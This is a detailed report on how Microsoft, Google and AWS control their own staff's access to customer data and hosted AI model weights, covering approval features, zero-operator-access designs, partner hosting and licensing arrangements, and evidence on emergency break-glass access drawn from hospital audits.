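For models that Google sells through the platform, such as Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, approval requests go to the customer using the model, who is the wrong party to protect its weights. The same is true on Azure. A bank that uses one of these models can enrol in Access Approval to protect its own data, which since October 2025 has included the models it fine-tunes there. But the bank does not fully control its prompts, because Google Cloud does not use customers' keys to encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs of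 prompts and answers for its most advanced models, and authorised employees may read prompts that its systems flag.

### Google's rules for its own staff

When Google skips customer approval, the remaining protection comes from its internal rules. Google has described these rules publicly for years, and its descriptions have changed in important ways.

In a white paper on privileged access, Google Cloud (2020) wrote that staff had no access to customer data by default. An engineer who needed it had to be on the access list for the resource and use a trusted device and a physical security key. She then had to use tools that compared her stated reason, such as a support ticket, with her role. Some also required another employee's authorisation.

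During outages, engineers used tools with direct access to the data, and a security team audited the logs. Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, which includes Barrett and colleagues' chapter on break-glass access, describes a similar approach.

The white paper called customers "the ultimate arbiter of access to their data", but exempted outages, security incidents and legal requirements from their approval. It said that two groups of support staff needed customer approval for access, and did not mention the software and reliability engineers who handled the hardest faults. Google's current overview says that engineering teams need approval too. This matters for weights because those engineers are the most likely to work on the machines that run a model.

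Google's written rule about involving a second person has also become stricter. In 2020 Google wrote that it should be "extremely difficult" for an employee to reach customer data alone. Its February 2025 description says that staff cannot access customer data unless another individual approves. But the same document lists a colleague's approval as a condition for access only "if required by the tools", and another current Google Cloud page still has the older wording. A lab that wants to rely on a second approver should therefore ask which tools require one, and whether they include the tools that engineers use in an outage.

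Google also searches its logs for suspicious access in real time, and its systems can automatically revoke an employee's access. Investigators separate from the engineering teams then determine whether the access was a mistake, a fault or an attack. Google lists recovering intellectual property as one possible remedy for accidental access. Google could recover model weights if the engineer had left a copy on one of its own machines, but not if the file had already gone elsewhere.

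## What does AWS use in place of customer approval?

AWS does not appear to sell a general product that lets customers approve access by its operators. For some services, AWS says its staff have no technical means of accessing customer data, so customers would have nothing to approve. For the rest, it relies on internal limits, approval by colleagues, logging and separate monitoring teams. A large lab could have negotiated a right of approval privately.

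When support staff need to see a customer's data, Microsoft's security guidance for customers who use several clouds recommends Customer Lockbox on Azure and Access Approval on Google Cloud. For AWS, it suggests only that the customer open a support case and then grant read-only access or share a screen. Microsoft is a competitor and the guidance is a few years old, but AWS's own documents don't contradict it. AWS has a feature called Multi-party approval, but *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a tool for the customer's own staff, who can use it to require a group's agreement before somebody opens a protected backup.

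AWS says that its support staff have no access to customer data. They work through dedicated roles with published permissions, and the customer's activity log, CloudTrail, records each use. Customers can disable these roles, so a lab can block ordinary support access in advance rather than refuse requests one at a time, as it would with Lockbox. If the lab then needs help, it can share its screen while its own employee operates the computer.

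### The general rule for AWS staff

AWS prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data for any purpose, including maintenance, unless the customer requests it, AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse, or the law requires it. Unlike Microsoft and Google, AWS lists no exception for outages. The rule applies to well over a hundred services, including Bedrock, S3 storage, and SageMaker, which customers use to train and run models.

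A lab should be careful about relying on this rule for model weights, because AWS defines "customer data" there as the personal data that customers upload, and weights are not personal data in any ordinary sense. AWS's service terms instead use the phrase "Your Content", which fits weights in a lab's own account much better.

AWS says that when staff have to reach internal systems that may hold customer data, for example to fix a fault, it adds "an additional layer of control to restrict, evaluate, and monitor operator access". This is the closest its public description comes to an emergency procedure, but it omits who evaluates the access, how long it lasts and whether the customer is told. AWS also says its operations never require access to a customer's data without the customer's knowledge and authorisation. Both statements can be true if operators repair these systems without opening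 the data inside, but AWS does not explain how the two are compatible.

The everyday controls are more detailed. Operators receive short-lived credentials and must use a secure workstation and a hardware security token. Their tools allow only limited operations, and sensitive ones need more than one person's approval. AWS has no shared team accounts, so it can trace each action to an individual. Software on each machine quickly copies the record of that action to a central system run by the security team. An alert goes off if the software stops, so an insider who switches off the logging should be noticed. One team runs the system that grants access and another runs the system that monitors it, so a corrupt administrator in either team would need help from the other.

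These controls resemble those at Google and Microsoft and have the same weakness for a lab, because everyone who approves or monitors the access works for the host.

### Machines without a login

AWS's stronger claim concerns EC2, its service for renting out virtual machines. EC2 runs on the Nitro System, a combination of special hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017. On an ordinary server, administrators can access everything through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. AWS moved storage, networking and overall control of the server onto separate Nitro cards and built a minimal hypervisor with no command line. A security chip checks that nobody has altered the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.

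If the engineer in the three-in-the-morning example worked for AWS, she could not open a command line on a Nitro server running a lab's model. AWS says this applies even to operators with the highest privileges. She could use only a fixed set of administrative interfaces (APIs), which check her identity and permissions and log what she does. None would let her read the machine's memory or its encrypted disks.

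The design also leaves out break-glass access, meaning emergency procedures that bypass or remove the security measures. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review that the security consultancy NCC Group carried out for AWS, lists these procedures among the things the design forbids. It also lists running commands of the operator's own choosing, giving one machine a special software patch, moving a customer's data to another machine and acting without leaving a log.

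Operators still need to work when other systems have failed, so each receives a digital token that works only for particular resources and soon expires. According to Redford and Kuan, tokens last long enough for operators to keep working if the service that issues them goes down, but not long enough to be very useful to a thief. Quotas also limit how many resources one operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could therefore disrupt some machines, much as a small hardware failure would, but could not read what was on them.

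This approach makes repairs harder. AWS acknowledges that its operators cannot debug some rare, subtle faults on the machine where they occur. If the customer asks, AWS works with them to try to reproduce the fault on special hardware outside the production system. A lab might be able to use random numbers instead of its real weights for this, as long as the fault did not depend on the real weights.

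The protection also has to cover the AI chips. AWS says its operators have no mechanism for accessing data that customers send to an accelerator or graphics processor, which would include a lab's weights.

AWS has also put the claim into its contract. Its service terms of May 2026 state that its personnel have no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" a customer's content on a Nitro machine or on an encrypted disk attached to one. If the claim proved false, a lab that ran its own weights on EC2 could argue that AWS had broken the contract. The promise doesn't cover unencrypted disks, so the lab would need to encrypt every disk that holds weights.

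### What NCC Group checked

AWS commissioned NCC Group's review in the last quarter of 2022, and the work continued into 2023. AWS supplied seven claims for the consultants to assess:

- AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server.
- No administrative interface can reach customer content on the server.
- Employees have no way to reach customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted disks.
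- Employees have no way to reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- The administrative interfaces always check identity and permission.
- AWS always logs the use of those interfaces.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, which an authorised deployment service installs, and no employee can install code directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. They found no gap in the design that would undermine those claims, and no other way for an operator to log in or gain privileged access.

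The consultants based these conclusions on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on design documents. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and kept no copies. They did no practical testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and the physical security of the data centres. The consultants state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

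The review also gives no assurance about later changes to the technology or to AWS's policy, whether voluntary or compelled. That caveat matters to a lab worried about a government order, because the review tested whether the design allows operator access, not whether somebody could make AWS change it.

The consultants reason in part that AWS employees have no motive to access customers' data and that such access would run against the company's business aims. This is more convincing for a retailer's sales records than for the weights of a leading model, which an employee could sell and which would interest Amazon's own model developers. The technical findings don't depend on the argument about motives.

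AWS has described the review more broadly than its scope supports. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer who worked on EC2, quotes the consultants' qualification that they were judging the design in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. But *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides for a 2026 conference, says without that qualification that the review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. A fair summary is that outside experts questioned the people who built Nitro and found its design sound on paper. That is valuable because a hidden emergency login would have been an obvious thing to ask about, but the experts would not have found one that the engineers concealed.

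AWS has since produced evidence about some of the software that NCC Group left out. In 2026 it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which isolates virtual machines on the same server from one another. Wilson reports that 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof support it, including a proof that information cannot flow between virtual machines without authorisation. Saidi, another AWS engineer, writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. The proofs are much stronger evidence than interviews, but they mainly address the risk of one customer spying on another. They do not stop AWS from releasing different software that could access the weights.

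### Encryption keys and stored files

AWS uses the term "zero operator access" for services where its operators have no technical means of accessing customer data. Besides EC2, AWS names four examples: its Key Management Service (KMS), Lambda (which runs short programs), Elastic Kubernetes Service (which runs containers) and Wickr (a messaging service). Other services may qualify too.

KMS matters most to a lab that stores encrypted weights. The service keeps keys in hardware security modules, physical devices built to resist tampering. AWS says that a key is readable only inside these modules and only while in use, and that the modules erase the memory holding it whenever they shut down or reset, even by accident. Cutting power to a module therefore destroys the readable key rather than exposing it.

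AWS operators still have to manage the modules, and they need each other's approval to do so. Two operators each sign a command with a personal cryptographic key. The module then checks each signature against its list of operators and, according to AWS, verifies that this combination of people satisfies the rule for that command. The hardware enforces the approval, so an operator cannot skip it by persuading a colleague to ignore a missing signature. Only AWS operators sign, so the customer has no part in the approval.

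AWS has also strengthened its claim about KMS. In its technical paper on the service, AWS (2016) promised that no single Amazon employee could gain access to a customer's master keys, which left open whether several employees could do so together. AWS also said that the service had no mechanism for exporting keys in readable form. It now says that its operators have no technical means of accessing the keys.

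AWS does not list S3, where a lab would most naturally store its weights file, among its services with zero operator access. AWS's general limits on staff still apply to S3, but the main technical protection comes from the lab's encryption key. When one of the lab's servers requests the weights, S3 needs KMS to decrypt the file, so it sends KMS cryptographic proof that the lab made the request, using a mechanism called Forward Access Sessions. S3 cannot use the lab's key without that proof, and AWS says it has no master credential that would let one service open a customer's resources in another without the customer's authorisation. CloudTrail records these requests, so the lab can look for any that its own servers did not make.

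This protects the file on S3's disks, but the protection is weaker while S3 is handling a genuine request, because S3 usually decrypts the file itself and the readable weights pass through its servers. A lab can avoid this by encrypting the weights before uploading them and decrypting them only on its own Nitro machines. It would then depend much less on S3's internal rules.

### Mantle and the models on Bedrock

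In the setups described so far, the lab controls its own machines and keys. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the models on an engine called Mantle and sells access to them. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains how the company extended the Nitro approach to this service.

Mantle has none of the tools engineers normally use to log in to a machine. AWS does not install Secure Shell, the standard program for opening a remote command line, or its own equivalent, Session Manager. It also leaves out serial consoles, which engineers use when a machine's network connection has failed. AWS says that its operators have no way to sign in to the underlying computers. The engineer in the example could not open a command line here either, even though the machine belonged to her employer's own service.

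Mantle also accepts a software update only if its signature is valid. It uses attestation, with signed measurements from a security component called NitroTPM.

By August 2026, AWS's documentation said that Mantle ran every Bedrock model, though it may not have done so when AWS announced it. Developers can send prompts to Bedrock at two addresses, one of which has "mantle" in its name. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that both lead to the same engine, so all Bedrock models benefit from its zero operator access design. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product. Under AWS's service terms, Anthropic processes those customers' prompts outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chooses.

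AWS promises that no one working for AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access customer data in Mantle, and it gives prompts and answers as examples of that data. It makes no such promise about model weights. AWS mentions weights only once in the post, where it says that signed attestation measurements back the services that handle weights and process prompts.

The design still protects weights in practice, whatever the promise covers, because an operator who cannot sign in to a machine cannot copy a model from its memory that way. Wilson also lists as a challenge of AI that inference must not expose "inputs or model weights to operators", and presents Nitro as the answer. This shows that AWS engineers have weights in mind, although Wilson states this protection as a requirement and does not mention Bedrock.

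AWS's post does not describe where the copy of a lab's weights that Mantle loads on Bedrock is stored, which key protects it or which staff can reach it. The answers depend partly on who owns the account that holds the copy. The post also does not specify who checks the attestation measurements. A lab that runs its own EC2 machines can check them itself and withhold a decryption key if they are wrong. AWS may give its partner labs a similar right on Bedrock, but it has not said so publicly.

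AWS's terms explicitly limit access to one kind of weights on Bedrock, the versions of some models that customers fine-tune with their own data. AWS promises that the original developer cannot access a customised model, and that AWS will not access or use it except as necessary to maintain or provide Bedrock, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. "Access" may include access by the service's automated systems, which have to load a model to run it. But AWS's commitment about its own access is weaker than its promise for Nitro machines, where it says that its staff have no technical means of access. This commitment also covers only the customer's version of the model and gives the lab that trained the base model no rights.

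### When AWS keeps and reads prompts

AWS makes exceptions to zero operator access on Bedrock to detect abuse. These exceptions apply to prompts and answers, and do not let reviewers see a model's weights.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out different rules for different models. For most OpenAI models, if an automated classifier flags a prompt or answer, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days so that other software can check it for abuse. OpenAI's openly published models are exempt. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. For any model, AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

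Customers that qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use the two Claude models without retention until the end of 2026. AWS does not keep prompts for many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

AWS asks for something like customer approval only for human review of Fable prompts. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the model's developer requires this review as a condition of access, though AWS carries it out and does not share the prompts with the developer. Before using either Fable model, a customer must choose the `aws_review` setting, which permits AWS to keep and read its prompts. Otherwise Bedrock rejects its requests. A company can forbid the setting across its organisation, but it then loses access to those models.

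The customer gives this permission once, for all of its future prompts to those models in a project or region, whereas with Lockbox and Access Approval it decides on individual access requests. AWS's documents differ on how much the permission covers. The abuse-detection page says human review is limited to flagged material, while the retention page says AWS may review the data "on any request".

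## Who must approve access when a lab's weights are hosted by a partner?

Who must approve access depends mainly on whose account holds the weights. If a lab rents machines and runs its model on them itself, the lab is the cloud company's customer, and Microsoft or Google may have to ask the lab before an operator opens its data. If the host runs the model and sells access to it, public documents point only to the host's own staff as approvers. If the host has its own licence to the model, no published term requires it to ask the lab.

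A lab can be in all three positions at once, with copies of the same model in different accounts. An approval rule for one copy does not cover the others, so the lab has to settle who must approve access to each copy.

### When the lab rents the machines

Leading labs rent large amounts of computing power. Anthropic's arrangements include up to a million Google chips, a deal for Amazon's Trainium chips reported at nearly $100 billion, and capacity in two data-centre clusters for which it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). OpenAI agreed to spend a further $250 billion on Azure (Thurrott, *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again*). It also arranged in 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud and later planned to buy two gigawatts of Trainium capacity (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

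These figures show that the labs are cloud customers, but not how their accounts are set up. In the simplest case, a lab rents ordinary virtual machines and storage in its own account and puts its weights there. On Azure and Google Cloud, the lab's own staff can then receive the approval requests if they have turned the feature on and the services they use support it. AWS sends no such requests for its Nitro machines because, it says, its operators have no way to log in to them.

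The largest deals may not fit this simple case. A lab might take over a whole cluster of AI chips under a custom contract, and the approval products cover only the services that each cloud company lists. SpaceX's clusters fall outside Microsoft's and Google's approval products, so the contract determines whether anyone at SpaceX needs Anthropic's approval for access. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the agreement runs through May 2029 and that either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. The notice period should give Anthropic time to move its work and erase its files, but it doesn't determine who may access the machines in the meantime.

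AWS offers the clearest public contrast between a lab running its own model and a partner running it, because AWS sells Claude both ways. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. In May 2026, it also launched Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach and pay for through their AWS accounts but which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic processes the prompts and sets the usage limits on that platform, while AWS does both on Bedrock.

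Anthropic can operate the platform even where AWS owns the hardware. AWS's terms let Anthropic process prompts elsewhere, but Anthropic says it runs the models on AWS infrastructure for customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026. Older workspaces might still run elsewhere. Anthropic says the platform and Bedrock use separate pools of machines. Both services offer Claude Opus 5.5, so AWS's data centres probably hold at least two sets of copies of that model, one controlled by Anthropic and one by AWS.

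If Anthropic runs its set of weights in an ordinary AWS account on Nitro machines, AWS's contractual promise that its staff have no technical means of access should cover them. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not publish those details. A lab in this position could also shut out its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to build a machine image that does this and that other systems can check by attestation.

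The platform also lets customers encrypt their workspaces with their own keys. Those workspaces hold customers' prompts, files and other material, so withdrawing a key does not block anyone's access to the weights.

AWS warns that its compliance certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS, and tells customers to make their own checks. A bank that wants AWS's audits to cover how its prompts are handled would therefore choose Bedrock. But if Anthropic cared only about who could reach its weights, it would have reason to prefer Claude Platform on AWS, which it operates.

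### When the host runs the model

On Bedrock, AWS keeps the lab out to stop it from reading the prompts of AWS's customers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS has a dedicated deployment account for each model developer and that developers cannot enter these accounts. AWS's post on Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models, describes the account in which the models answer prompts as owned by Bedrock.

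Anthropic confirms the arrangement in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, saying that its personnel have no access to the machines that run the model. It calls this "zero operator access", which is confusing because AWS uses that term for keeping out AWS's own operators. Anthropic's statement is a promise to customers about Anthropic's staff, so it is not evidence that AWS's staff cannot reach the weights.

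Keeping the lab out protects prompts, but it makes the lab depend on AWS for information about its own model. Anthropic cannot open the account to read the access logs, check what software a machine is running or delete the weights. AWS could still send Anthropic logs or signed measurements from the machines without giving it access to the account, and may well do so.

An older description gave the lab a slightly larger role. An undated forum answer in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes AWS documentation in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's account could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permission to access Bedrock's. AWS's later answer doesn't mention the upload step, so it is unclear whether labs still have such an account and whether they could remove a model from it.

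Anthropic lists seven AWS regions, including Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, where Bedrock can handle a request without sending it to another region. Each of those regions must hold the weights of at least one Claude model, on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot access. AWS describes no step in which it asks Anthropic before its operators respond to a large failure of those machines.

AWS has made at least one public claim that covers weights directly. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes that Mantle launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". In its earlier post on Mantle, AWS had promised only to keep operators away from customer data. Herzog does not explain what the protection consists of or whether labs have any part in it. She most likely means that operators cannot log in to Mantle's machines.

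Google also runs other companies' models as a managed service, including Claude, Mistral's models and xAI's Grok. Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts or the models' answers with third parties, and says its platform certifications still apply when a customer uses a partner's model. It refers customers to the developers for details of the models themselves. Google's description is meant for the businesses sending the prompts, and does not cover where Google keeps a partner's weights, which of its staff can access them, or whether it tells the partner when they do.

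Google's internal rules probably restrict its staff's access to Claude's weights. The strictest rule requires staff to get another person's approval, but it applies to customer data. It covers the weights only if Google counts Anthropic as a customer when Anthropic supplies a model for Google to sell.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI works in much the same way. Where Customer Lockbox applies, Microsoft asks the business using the service to approve access to that business's own data. Anthropic also offers Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, but that does not by itself mean that Microsoft's engineers can reach Claude's weights. A cloud company can sell a model that the lab still operates, as with Claude Platform on AWS. Anyone assessing the risk should find out who runs the model before asking who approves access to it.

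The host also has considerable influence over how long it keeps a model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* tells customers that partners set the retirement dates on the platforms they operate, and that these dates can differ from Anthropic's own. AWS could therefore keep running a Claude model, and storing its weights, after Anthropic had retired the model from its own service.

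Retiring a model ends its sale, but deleting the weights is a separate step that Anthropic's guidance to customers does not describe. Herzog announced in her post that the Claude Fable 5 models would be "available again" on Bedrock the next day, so they had been taken off sale. A model that returns after an interruption may have stayed in AWS's storage throughout. A lab that wants its weights erased should ask the host to confirm that it has erased them, because a model's removal from sale does not show this.

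### When the host has its own licence

Microsoft has broader rights in OpenAI's models than an ordinary hosting provider or reseller would. Under new partnership terms announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud.

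The April announcement does not mention weights, but the previous version of the agreement, from October 2025, covered them explicitly. It set apart "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. OpenAI stated that research IP did not include model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and that Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework* reports that Microsoft's rights to models ran through 2032. Those rights extended to models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was declared, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

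OpenAI classed models intended only for research or internal use separately, as research IP. Microsoft's rights to that IP would last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft could have rights to these models without having received their weights, and neither company has said which unreleased models Microsoft holds, if any.

Some of these definitions may no longer apply after April 2026. Between the October and April announcements, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that OpenAI's new funding and partners had not changed the October terms. The April announcement said that the licence for models and products would "continue", which suggests that it still covers weights. But the announcement was only a summary of the agreement, and it mentioned neither research IP nor AGI.

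A licence sets out what Microsoft may do with a model but gives little indication of which engineers may access the machine that holds it. Microsoft needs the weights to run OpenAI's models in its own service, and it controls the machines, so its staff probably approve access to those copies under Microsoft's rules. OpenAI may have negotiated security conditions, and the "guardrails" could include some, but the companies have not published any.

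OpenAI is in its weakest position when it wants to take back a copy of its weights. A lab that rents machines can delete its files and leave, but OpenAI has announced no right to recall licensed weights before 2032, and it does not seem to have had one earlier. Under the original agreement, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, such a declaration threatened only Microsoft's access to later models, and Microsoft could have kept using the ones it had.

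Microsoft kept its copies of OpenAI's weights when exclusivity ended, but the change made it easier for OpenAI to place copies with other hosts, and AWS now sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. OpenAI is also an Azure customer, so Microsoft's data centres may contain some copies that OpenAI controls and others that Microsoft controls. If OpenAI enabled Customer Lockbox on the machines it rents, a Microsoft engineer would normally need OpenAI's approval to access its data there. The same engineer could access a server running the same model for Azure OpenAI with only her colleagues' approval.

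### Who approves, who is told and who can withdraw the weights

The table shows whether each answer comes from a document, is an inference, or has no public source. The documents about rented machines describe customer data, which includes a lab's weights when the lab loads them into its own account.

| | The lab rents the machines | The host sells access to the model | The host has its own licence (Microsoft and OpenAI) |
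|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the account?** | The lab (inference) | On Bedrock, AWS (document). At Google and for Azure OpenAI, the host (inference) | Microsoft, for the copies it runs itself (inference) |
| **Who can approve operator access to the weights?** | On Azure and Google Cloud, the lab, if it has enabled approval and no exception applies (document). On AWS's Nitro machines, nobody, because AWS says operators have no means of access (document) | The host's own staff (inference). Any right of the lab to approve: nothing public | Microsoft's own staff (inference). Any right of OpenAI to approve: nothing public |
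| **Who is notified?** | On Azure and Google Cloud, the lab, with exceptions (document) | The business using the model, about its own data only (document). Notice to the lab about its weights: nothing public | Notice to OpenAI: nothing public |
| **Who can withdraw the copy?** | The lab, by deleting its files and shutting down its machines (inference) | On Bedrock, AWS sets the date on which a Claude model retires (document). Any right of the lab to have the weights deleted: nothing public | Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 (document). Any right of OpenAI to recall the weights earlier: nothing public |

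### What private contracts might add

The conclusion that hosts of managed services do not ask labs for approval is based only on the fact that their public documents do not mention it. Those documents are written for businesses that buy access to models, which have little reason to care how AWS and Anthropic share responsibility for Claude's weights. The two companies could have agreed on a detailed approval procedure without telling customers. AWS describes no step in which Anthropic approves access, but that does not establish that Anthropic has no say.

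Some evidence suggests that labs have a say in how hosts run their models. AWS carries out human review of prompts for some models because their developers require it. A Bedrock customer can raise its Claude limit to five million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) per minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that a higher limit needs Anthropic's agreement.

Neither condition concerns weights. But a lab that could obtain a say over one customer's usage limit could also have asked for a say over access to the weights. Given what the weights are worth, the subject probably came up. It is less clear what the two sides agreed, since the host might have refused to let the lab delay emergency repairs.

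Published accounts of the deals don't show who must approve access. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. The SpaceX terms it reports are commercial, such as price, duration and cancellation notice. OpenAI and Microsoft likewise announced who pays whom, until when, and on which clouds OpenAI may sell. Terms on operator access would more likely be in a security annex, which companies have good reason to keep confidential.

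If such terms exist, their usefulness depends on how the host runs the model. A right to approve logins would help a lot on ordinary servers, where an operator may be able to open a command line, but hardly at all on Mantle, where AWS says nobody can log in. A lab with weights on Mantle would do better to negotiate a say over software updates, since new software is the more plausible way to reach the weights.

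A right to be notified promptly would burden the host much less than a right of approval, because it would not delay repairs. The lab could still start its own investigation while the logs were recent.

A right to audit the host would let a lab check who can open its weights, which the host's existing audits may not have tested because they concern customer data. The lab could also compare the host's record of emergency access with the outages the lab knows about, and check whether the host had erased old models, which it cannot otherwise see because it has no access to the account that holds them.

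## How well do emergency overrides and approval steps work in practice?

No public study appears to measure how often cloud staff use or misuse emergency access to model weights. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have studied emergency overrides for about twenty years, and from a few well-documented failures at technology companies. Some of these organisations let people in too easily, while others locked out the engineers they needed.

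### Hospitals and the routine exception

A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need a medical record that the hospital's rules normally keep from her. Many hospitals therefore let staff override the rules, as long as the system logs each override for later review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit properly. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded figures from a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of some 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

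Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that well-intentioned staff have to get around strict access rules to do ordinary work, because care is unpredictable and hard to fit into such rules. The same could happen at a cloud company. If engineers need break-glass access every week to fix the same fault, they probably lack a proper tool for fixing it. Frequent honest overrides would also make a dishonest one harder to notice.

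Australia has published unusually detailed figures for My Health Record, its national system of online health summaries. Patients can lock their records with a code, and health workers can override the lock when there is a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set any of the restrictions that an override bypasses in only 8.2% of cases. In the rest, staff had declared an emergency to open a record that was not locked.

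The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every override. Some clinics and other providers never replied, and some of the replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

By 2022, health workers were using the override about 546 times a month. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, then surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies for *Handling of personal information: emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024). According to the central log, all of them had used the override in 2022. Of the 222 that answered a question about this, 145 said they had not used it, and only 37 gave the right number of uses. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Written policies did not help much either, since almost half of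 the 89 organisations with a rule about recording emergency access said they kept no such records.

The survey found less evidence of deliberate abuse. Only 14 respondents (5%) reported using the override solely for reasons the law does not authorise. Another 65 said they had used it with the patient's consent, which may be lawful but is not emergency use. OAIC cautions that organisations with so little oversight may have missed some misuse.

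Microsoft and Google have security teams to monitor their staff's access, so the low rate of log review at small pharmacies probably doesn't apply to them. The more relevant finding is that the organisations using the override reported their own use unreliably, which the regulator could tell only because another body kept a complete log. A lab whose model runs as a managed service has no such second record unless its contract with the host provides for one.

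A complete log is of little use if it is too long for anyone to review. Fabbri and LeFevre report in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) that one system at the University of Michigan's hospitals produced over four million log records in a week. They proposed software that searches the hospital's other data for an innocent explanation of each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. People would then need to examine only the unexplained cases.

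*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that the method could explain more than 94% of accesses. At that rate, about 240,000 of every four million records a week would still need attention. The review also found that early work in this field mostly covered single providers and lacked validated measures of success, so it offers no dependable error rate for cloud logs.

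Access to weights should be easier to review than access to patient records, because far fewer people have a reason to log in to an inference server. A host could plausibly have someone examine every session. But a legitimate reason for logging in does not rule out misuse. If an engineer copied weights while repairing a real outage, her support ticket, her role and the fault itself would all account for the session, and this kind of software would set it aside as explained.

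### Allow now, review later

Hospitals' overrides are an example of what Dean Povey called "optimistic security" in 1999. In a companion paper, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey complains that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. He proposes allowing requests on the assumption that they are legitimate, then letting administrators audit the result and restore the system if that assumption was wrong.

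*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (2009), by Brucker and Petritsch of the software company SAP, presents a formal model that builds emergencies into the access rules. The usual approach was to prepare powerful emergency accounts in advance, perhaps with the passwords in a sealed envelope. Somebody can lose or steal such an account, and it typically gives its user far more power than one emergency requires.

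In their model, a policy is a set of rules that determines which actions the system allows. One policy "refines" another, written *p* ⊑ *q*, if *q* allows everything that *p* allows. An emergency level is any policy that allows everything in the regular policy and something more. The set of emergency levels is therefore

*L* = { *p* : *p*<sub>reg</sub> ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*<sub>reg</sub> },

where *p*<sub>reg</sub> is the regular policy. An authorised person can switch each level on or off. When a request arrives, the system tries the regular policy first and then the active emergency levels, starting with those closest to normal. It stops at the first one that allows the request.

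Each level can also impose obligations, such as detailed logging or a prompt that shows the user which rule she is about to override and has her confirm and justify it. If the system can't fulfil an obligation, it denies access, so an engineer couldn't use an override that required logging while the logging system was down. This protects the record, but a large outage could easily disable both the logging and the service she needs to repair.

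The access-control model governs how someone gets emergency access but does not establish whether later review is good enough. Povey's approach depends on the damage being reversible. An administrator can restore an altered setting or a deleted file from a backup, but cannot make someone forget a medical record or return every copy of a model's weights.

Hospitals accept this because one wrongly opened record does limited harm and the patient might otherwise die. Emergency access to model weights is much harder to justify, because one improper copy does far more harm and quick access usually only speeds up repairs to a service that may be able to run elsewhere in the meantime.

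Brucker and Petritsch give an example in which any user can read any patient's record in an emergency, but only the owner can change or delete it. That makes sense in a hospital, where a wrong entry about medication could kill someone. For hosted weights, the priorities should be roughly the reverse. A host can safely let an engineer restart a server, redirect its traffic or delete the server's copy of the model without prior approval, because a reviewer can correct a mistake the next day. Reading the server's memory or attaching storage needs approval beforehand.

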